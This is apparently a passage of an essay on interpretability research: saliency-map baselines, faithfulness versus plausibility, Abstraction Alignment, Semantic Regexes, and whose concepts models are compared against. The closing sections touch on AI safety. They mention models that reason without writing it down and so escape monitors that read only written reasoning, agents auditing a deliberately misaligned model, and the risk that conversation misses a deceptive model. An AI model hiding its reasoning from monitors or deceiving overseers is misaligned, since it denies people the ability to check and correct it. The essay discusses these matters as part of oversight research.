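The usual baseline is all black, but black pixels in an X-ray carry meaning. Boggust and colleagues give the example of black pixels that indicate a fracture. If black is 0 and white is 1, a black fracture pixel compared with a black baseline gets (0 − 0) × the average rate, which is 0 for any rate. The map therefore marks the pixel as irrelevant even if the diagnosis depends on it.

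If the average rate is −3 with a white baseline, the fracture score falls as the pixel gets brighter. The black pixel's attribution is then (0 − 1) × (−3) = +3, so it counts strongly in favour of a fracture. A white baseline is no safer in general, because it gives every white pixel an attribution of 0.

The program computed both maps correctly from the same model. The first compares each pixel with black, which is useless for pixels that are already black. A radiologist who sees only the heatmap can't tell which comparison it shows.

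### Whether faithfulness comes first

An explanation that suits its users can still misdescribe the model. That may be worse than no explanation, because the reader then trusts the model for a false reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness to the model from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. The judge may then base a legal decision on reasoning the model didn't use.

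They also argue that testing explanations on users can't detect this. If a system highlighted random meaningful words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would learn to reject the answers with highlighted punctuation. They would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false. The same objection applies to the agreement rates in the heartbeat study, which show whether people resisted wrong predictions but not whether they understood the model.

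Adebayo and colleagues showed that the danger is real for saliency maps. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that depends on what the network learned should change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions were soon scrambled, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so a person could easily miss the difference. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a trained model.

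Recent work supports the objection. In experiments reported in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), training methods that made a model's explanations more plausible improved their fidelity to the model less consistently than their plausibility, and one method that made the model more robust reduced fidelity. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) applies the argument to language models that explain their own answers. It cites studies in which people found these explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and warns that this can lead to unwarranted trust.

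Boggust and colleagues reply that faithfulness is too broad a goal, because every saliency map leaves out most of what the model does, and methods often pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others. They propose replacing faithfulness with more specific standards, such as input, label and model sensitivity, which users can weigh according to their task. U5, for example, first expected every method to be faithful, but ended up asking for label and model sensitivity and dismissing input sensitivity.

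Much of this is right, and their critics accept some of it. Jacovi and Goldberg want to measure faithfulness by degree, and allow that a method may be faithful enough for one task but not for another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Even the randomization result depends on the set-up. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) notes that Guided Backpropagation passes a later version of the test, which uses images that combine several objects.

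The reply goes too far in treating model sensitivity as one more preference, which Boggust and colleagues suggest users might give up if their model isn't changing. Randomizing the weights tests whether a map depends on the model at all. If a trained network and a random one produce the same map, the map can't explain the trained one, even to a person who will never use another model. Any task that involves understanding a model's predictions therefore requires model sensitivity. The 2018 rule that an interface should not mislead its users also supports this requirement.

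The interviews fit this reading better than the reply does. Of the eight people who ranked all ten attributes, six called model sensitivity essential, and nobody called label sensitivity unimportant. U8 was the exception on model sensitivity, but also doubted the existing tests, since a randomized layer might have been redundant anyway. An explanation therefore has to meet a minimum standard before anyone asks whom it suits, and researchers have to check this on the model, because users can't see whether the explanation meets it. Above that minimum, people can reasonably weigh the attributes differently, as U4 and U8 do with minimality.

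*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a test that both sides could use. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The imaginary punctuation system would probably do badly, because its highlights show whether an answer is right but not what would change it. The heartbeat editor would suit this test. One physician guessed that the model had called a beat abnormal because it was narrow, predicted that stretching it would move the output towards normal, and was right. Researchers could score such predictions from users of each display.

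## Comparing what models learn with what people know

A physician who predicts how a model will respond to a stretched heartbeat is checking the model against their own knowledge of hearts. They make the comparison in their head and can check only one trace at a time. Since 2022, Satyanarayan and co-authors have been recording the human knowledge used in such comparisons so that a program can repeat them across a whole dataset.

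*Shared Interest* (2022), which Angie Boggust wrote with Satyanarayan and others, compares saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels a model relied on, with the parts of each photograph that people mark as important, such as a dog. Its program scores how much the two regions overlap. If the dog covers 100 pixels and the map highlights 50, of which 40 are on the dog, the regions share 40 of the 110 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 36%. By combining scores like this with whether the model was right, the researchers found eight recurring patterns. In one, the model gives the right answer but relies only on the background, which would not be visible from its accuracy alone.

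These scores are only as accurate as the saliency map, and they compare image regions, not concepts. A model can rely on exactly the right pixels and still relate concepts in ways people wouldn't, such as treating dogs as a kind of doormat.

### From willow to tree

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025), which Satyanarayan co-wrote, compares a model's uncertainty with a map of human concepts to find out which ideas the model treats as related. The map is an abstraction graph, in which each node is a concept and each link runs from a specific concept to a more general one, such as from willow to tree. Many fields already maintain such graphs, including medicine's classification of diseases and linguistics' WordNet, a large database of how English words relate.

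The program first matches each of the model's possible outputs to a node. It runs the model on one input and gives each matched node the model's probability for that output. It then works upwards from the most specific level, adding each node's value to the node above it. The value of "flower", for example, is the sum of the probabilities for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a tree, from a dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups. The model splits its confidence roughly 60/20/20 among three kinds of tree. Say it gives 0.61 to willow, 0.21 to oak and 0.18 to maple. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, here in bits, where an even choice between two options carries 1 bit:

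−(0.61 × log₂ 0.61 + 0.21 × log₂ 0.21 + 0.18 × log₂ 0.18) ≈ 1.35 bits

One level up, "tree" receives a probability of 0.61 + 0.21 + 0.18 = 1, so the entropy at that level is 0. The human concept "tree" therefore accounts for all of the model's uncertainty, which is only about the kind of tree.

The paper compares this photograph with two others that have about the same split. The table uses the same three numbers for each photograph, with 0.61 for the first class listed.

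| Classes the model confuses | Values one level up | Bits among classes | Bits one level up | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow, oak, maple | Tree 1.00 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 0.61, aquatic mammals 0.39 | 1.35 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Elephant, mushroom and a class from another group | Three groups: 0.61, 0.21, 0.18 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the probabilities would think the model was equally confused in all three cases. The graph distinguishes a harmless lack of detail from a confusion that no human category explains. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the model may have linked elephants and mushrooms because both are grey.

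The last column is the paper's main measure, abstraction match, which the program averages over many inputs. Another measure, concept co-confusion, finds pairs of concepts between which the model often divides its confidence. For a single input, confidence values of 0.4 and 0.6 score 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.47. The third measure, subgraph preference, counts how often the highest value lies in one part of the graph rather than another.

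Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals little when a model is confidently correct. Such an answer has no uncertainty to remove, so its abstraction match is 0, the same as in the elephant and mushroom example. The method also uses only the model's outputs, assuming that a model confuses the things it represents as similar. Unlike the 2018 interfaces, it does not show the hidden layers.

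### Three kinds of expert work

The researchers tried the method on an image classifier themselves, then interviewed seven experts who used it on language models and medical records.

The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. In nearly half of its decisions it was confident in either one class or one group, as with the tree, but these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter of decisions its predictions were spread across at least four unrelated concepts, and these accounted for half of its mistakes. So most of its errors were not harmless. It did better on photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, where the concept "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty.

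Three language model researchers used the method to study how specific a model's answers are. In a standard test, a model completes "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in" and is checked for whether it ranks "Alberta" above "Canada". For occupations, the researchers used WordNet to expand the comparison from two possible answers to more than 1,500 concepts on nine levels. The standard test would have marked a model wrong for calling a composer a photographer, but the graph showed that all of the model's confidence was on kinds of artist. One expert suggested having models give the most specific answer that exceeds a chosen level of confidence, which in this case would be "artist".

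The broader comparison also changed the benchmark results. On the older test, the model BERT-large ranked the specific answer above the general one for 72% of occupations and 42% of locations. When the researchers compared every more specific answer with every more general one, the figures rose to 82% and 97%. Some of this increase may come from the measure, because a part of the graph with more words is more likely to contain a high value. The five models tested were also small and several years old.

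Two medical coders and two managers of disease codes examined MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records that researchers use to train automatic coding systems. The graph they used was ICD-9, an older version of the World Health Organization's disease classification, with 21,116 nodes. Its values came from the codes that hospital staff had assigned, so the experts were comparing people with other people, not with a model. They noticed few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a system trained on these records might do badly in a maternity clinic. They also found many codes for "unspecified" conditions, which a careful coder avoids by asking the doctor for details.

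These interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and had no comparison group. They show that experts can raise useful questions with the display, but not that experts would find more problems with it than with another method. The findings have some outside support, since the World Health Organization had itself made the codes more specific in the next version of its classification.

### A grammar for features

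Abstraction Alignment requires concepts that people have already named. But researchers find thousands of unnamed features inside a language model, often by using sparse autoencoders. To label a feature, they usually show another language model some passages that activate it and ask for a description in English. These descriptions can be long and vague, and two descriptions of the same feature may have little in common.

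*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the English with a small formal language. Satyanarayan is again a co-author, as is Dominik Moritz, who worked with him on Vega-Lite. The researchers surveyed thousands of features by hand and added a term to the language when they kept meeting a pattern it couldn't express. The resulting language has three basic units and three ways of modifying them.

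| Part | What it does | Example of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Matches an exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Matches any form of a word | "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Matches members of a category | "red", "blue" |
| Context | Limits a pattern to one topic | "Green Party" but not "green apple" |
| Composition | Joins patterns or offers alternatives | "black and white", "green or yellow" |
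| Quantification | Makes part of a pattern optional | "a red rose", "a daisy" |

For instance, the description `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` means any time of day followed by exactly "p.m.". A few parts combine into many descriptions, as with Vega-Lite's selections.

The paper's results are less favourable to these descriptions than its claim that they are as accurate as natural language. The researchers compared the descriptions with two English methods on three sets of features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2, using six measures of accuracy. The better English method had the higher average in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.70 against 0.68, and others were large, such as 0.77 against 0.58. The formal language was statistically no more than 5% worse in five of the 18 comparisons, and it beat the weaker English method on several measures.

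The comparison was somewhat uneven. The better English method used 20 example passages for each feature, while the formal method used 10. The language model that wrote and graded the descriptions could also already handle English well, but it was given only a short explanation of the new formal language. Its mistakes in reading that language would lower the scores even where a person would have understood the description.

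The clearer gains are in length and consistency. The median description in the formal language was 41 characters long, against 139 for the better English method. When the researchers described the same feature repeatedly from different passages, the formal descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, while the better English method never produced identical descriptions. Because the formal descriptions have countable parts, the researchers could also compare the complexity of features across a whole model. Features in later layers needed longer descriptions and more categories, which fits earlier evidence that features become more complex with depth.

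In a user study, 24 AI experts from the researchers' organization read descriptions of 12 features. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Their score was the feature's highest activation on the matching phrases minus its activation on the near miss. The score measures how well people can predict the model's behavior, which the heartbeat editor could also have tested. For 9 of the 12 features, average scores were at least as high with descriptions in the formal language as with descriptions in English.

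For the "p.m." feature, everyone who saw the formal description included "p.m." in their phrases. One person who read the English description took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m." English worked better for a feature that responds to days of the week within full sentences, because the formal description led many people to write a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

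The researchers chose features that both methods described accurately, so the study can't show how people cope with a bad description. They used the study to gain qualitative insight and left a statistical test of the benefit to larger studies.

### Have words stopped losing information?

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Satyanarayan and his co-authors preferred pictures to labels such as "floppy ear". They also warned that a network may learn abstractions so alien that natural language would "fail us entirely". *Semantic Regexes* (2025), however, describes features in words.

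Part of the tension disappears because the models are different. The 2018 article called for symbols that suit the network's medium, and a language model's medium is text. A symbol such as "p.m." is therefore an example of what the feature responds to, so it loses very little information about the feature.

However, a field is the kind of label the earlier article warned about. One feature in the 2025 study responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its description, "musician", wrongly implies that it would also respond strongly to "guitarist". Fields become more common in later layers, so the problem is probably worst for the features that are hardest to understand.

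Consistency also has a drawback. In Gemma 2, two features in different layers both respond to the word "Advertisement" and receive the same description, which helps researchers find duplicates. But several floppy-ear detectors would probably also share a description, and a reader would wrongly take them for duplicates. The language has no term for an abstraction unfamiliar to people, because it grew out of patterns its designers could recognize. When a feature mixes many meanings, its description can become an incoherent string of alternatives.

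So structured language addresses the warning for exact words and word forms, but not for categories. A display could show the description next to passages that activate the feature. The user study compared only two kinds of description. It did not test example passages alone, which are the closest equivalent of the 2018 pictures.

A method from Anthropic measures how much information is lost when a model's activations are turned into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. If the text leaves something out, the rebuilt activation will usually be less accurate. However, the training rewards only the reconstruction, so it does not directly encourage text that people understand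 correctly.

### Whose concepts?

Comparing a model's concepts with "human" concepts requires choosing whose concepts to use. WordNet and ICD-9 record what institutions have agreed on, but two doctors with different careers may organize diseases differently. Boggust and colleagues warn that relying on formal graphs can favour dominant views and leave out knowledge that is hard to formalize. They suggest making graphs for a single hospital or clinician, which would also let someone look for a model that complements their own way of thinking.

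Satyanarayan has worked on this question with the anthropologist Graham Jones. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2025) proposes combining interpretability with linguistic anthropology, the study of language as part of social life, to examine how language models represent the links between language and culture. A single graph of English words would leave out many of these links, because the same phrase can mean different things in different communities.

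In an earlier essay, *Intelligence as Agency*, Satyanarayan and Jones (2024) judge generative AI by whether it empowers or constrains human action. By that standard, a model that matches an official graph perfectly could still be a bad tool if it leaves its users with fewer choices, and it also matters who can use interpretability. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) mapped existing interfaces to the internals of models and found that most serve expert auditors and few serve lay users.

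### When the model is right and the graph is wrong

A model may group things in an unfamiliar way because it has learned a pattern that people have missed. If researchers treat the human graph as the correct answer, they will count that discovery as an error.

*Abstraction Alignment* gives a partial answer, because it sometimes attributes the mismatch to the graph. The dataset puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. Biological differences such as gills and blowholes are hard to see in a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, so it is reasonable for a model to group these animals by appearance. The dataset also requires exactly five classes in every group, which results in two arbitrary groups of vehicles. The "unspecified" disease codes were a flaw in the medical scheme as well as in how hospitals used it. In each case, a person considered the mismatch and decided whether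 to change the model, the data or the graph.

None of these cases shows a model learning something people didn't already know. People can already see that a shark looks like a dolphin, and the World Health Organization had already revised its codes. The medical example did not include a model. A real discovery would also be hard to detect with this method. If people lack the concept, the graph has no node for it, so the model's confidence may look scattered across unrelated groups. If the model is confidently correct, there is no uncertainty to analyse.

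People may therefore need to learn the model's concepts before they can compare them with their own. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should teach people these concepts. In agentic interpretability, a model converses with a person, infers what they know and what confuses them, and adapts its explanations. The proposal builds on work that taught chess grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues give the hypothetical example, which they have not tested, of a future tutor that might name a new concept, set puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions. If it worked, people could add the new concept to their graph, which would then record what the model has learned as well as what people know.

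### When machines do the reading

Satyanarayan's case assumes that a person will use the explanation. Increasingly, the user is another AI system, and a program that reads activations doesn't need a well-designed heatmap. In the accuracy tests for *Semantic Regexes*, the same language model wrote and graded the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their text translations to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents outperformed those using baseline methods. Transluce says on its *Research* page that it is training models to be "superhuman" at answering questions about how other models behave.

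Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a practical reason for this trend. Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand how networks work, and now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One concern is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Overseers who read only a model's written reasoning would miss more, so the team wants monitoring that inspects activations directly. Nobody could read every activation of a model in constant use, so software will probably do much of that work.

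Kim and colleagues would still object to leaving people out. They value human understanding for its own sake as well as for debugging, because people who stop learning about their models will fall behind the models. But their method depends on a cooperative model, and they accept that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model. They also accept that direct inspection may suit high-stakes safety work better.

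Another reply is that people must still read the result and act on it. This is an inference from Satyanarayan's work, and he is not known to have made the argument himself. When an AI agent audits a model, its report becomes the interface that someone uses to decide whether to release the model. Lindsey also sees a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment", which matters only if people read it. The report's design could affect readers' judgment. The clinicians who received pre-filled annotations looked less hard for what the program had missed, and readers of a finished audit might do the same.

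This reply doesn't cover a monitor that blocks a dangerous action by itself in a fraction of a second. Its developers can judge it by how many dangerous actions it stops and how many harmless ones it blocks, and no display affects either number. They do need an interface to choose how cautious the monitor should be or to investigate something it let through.
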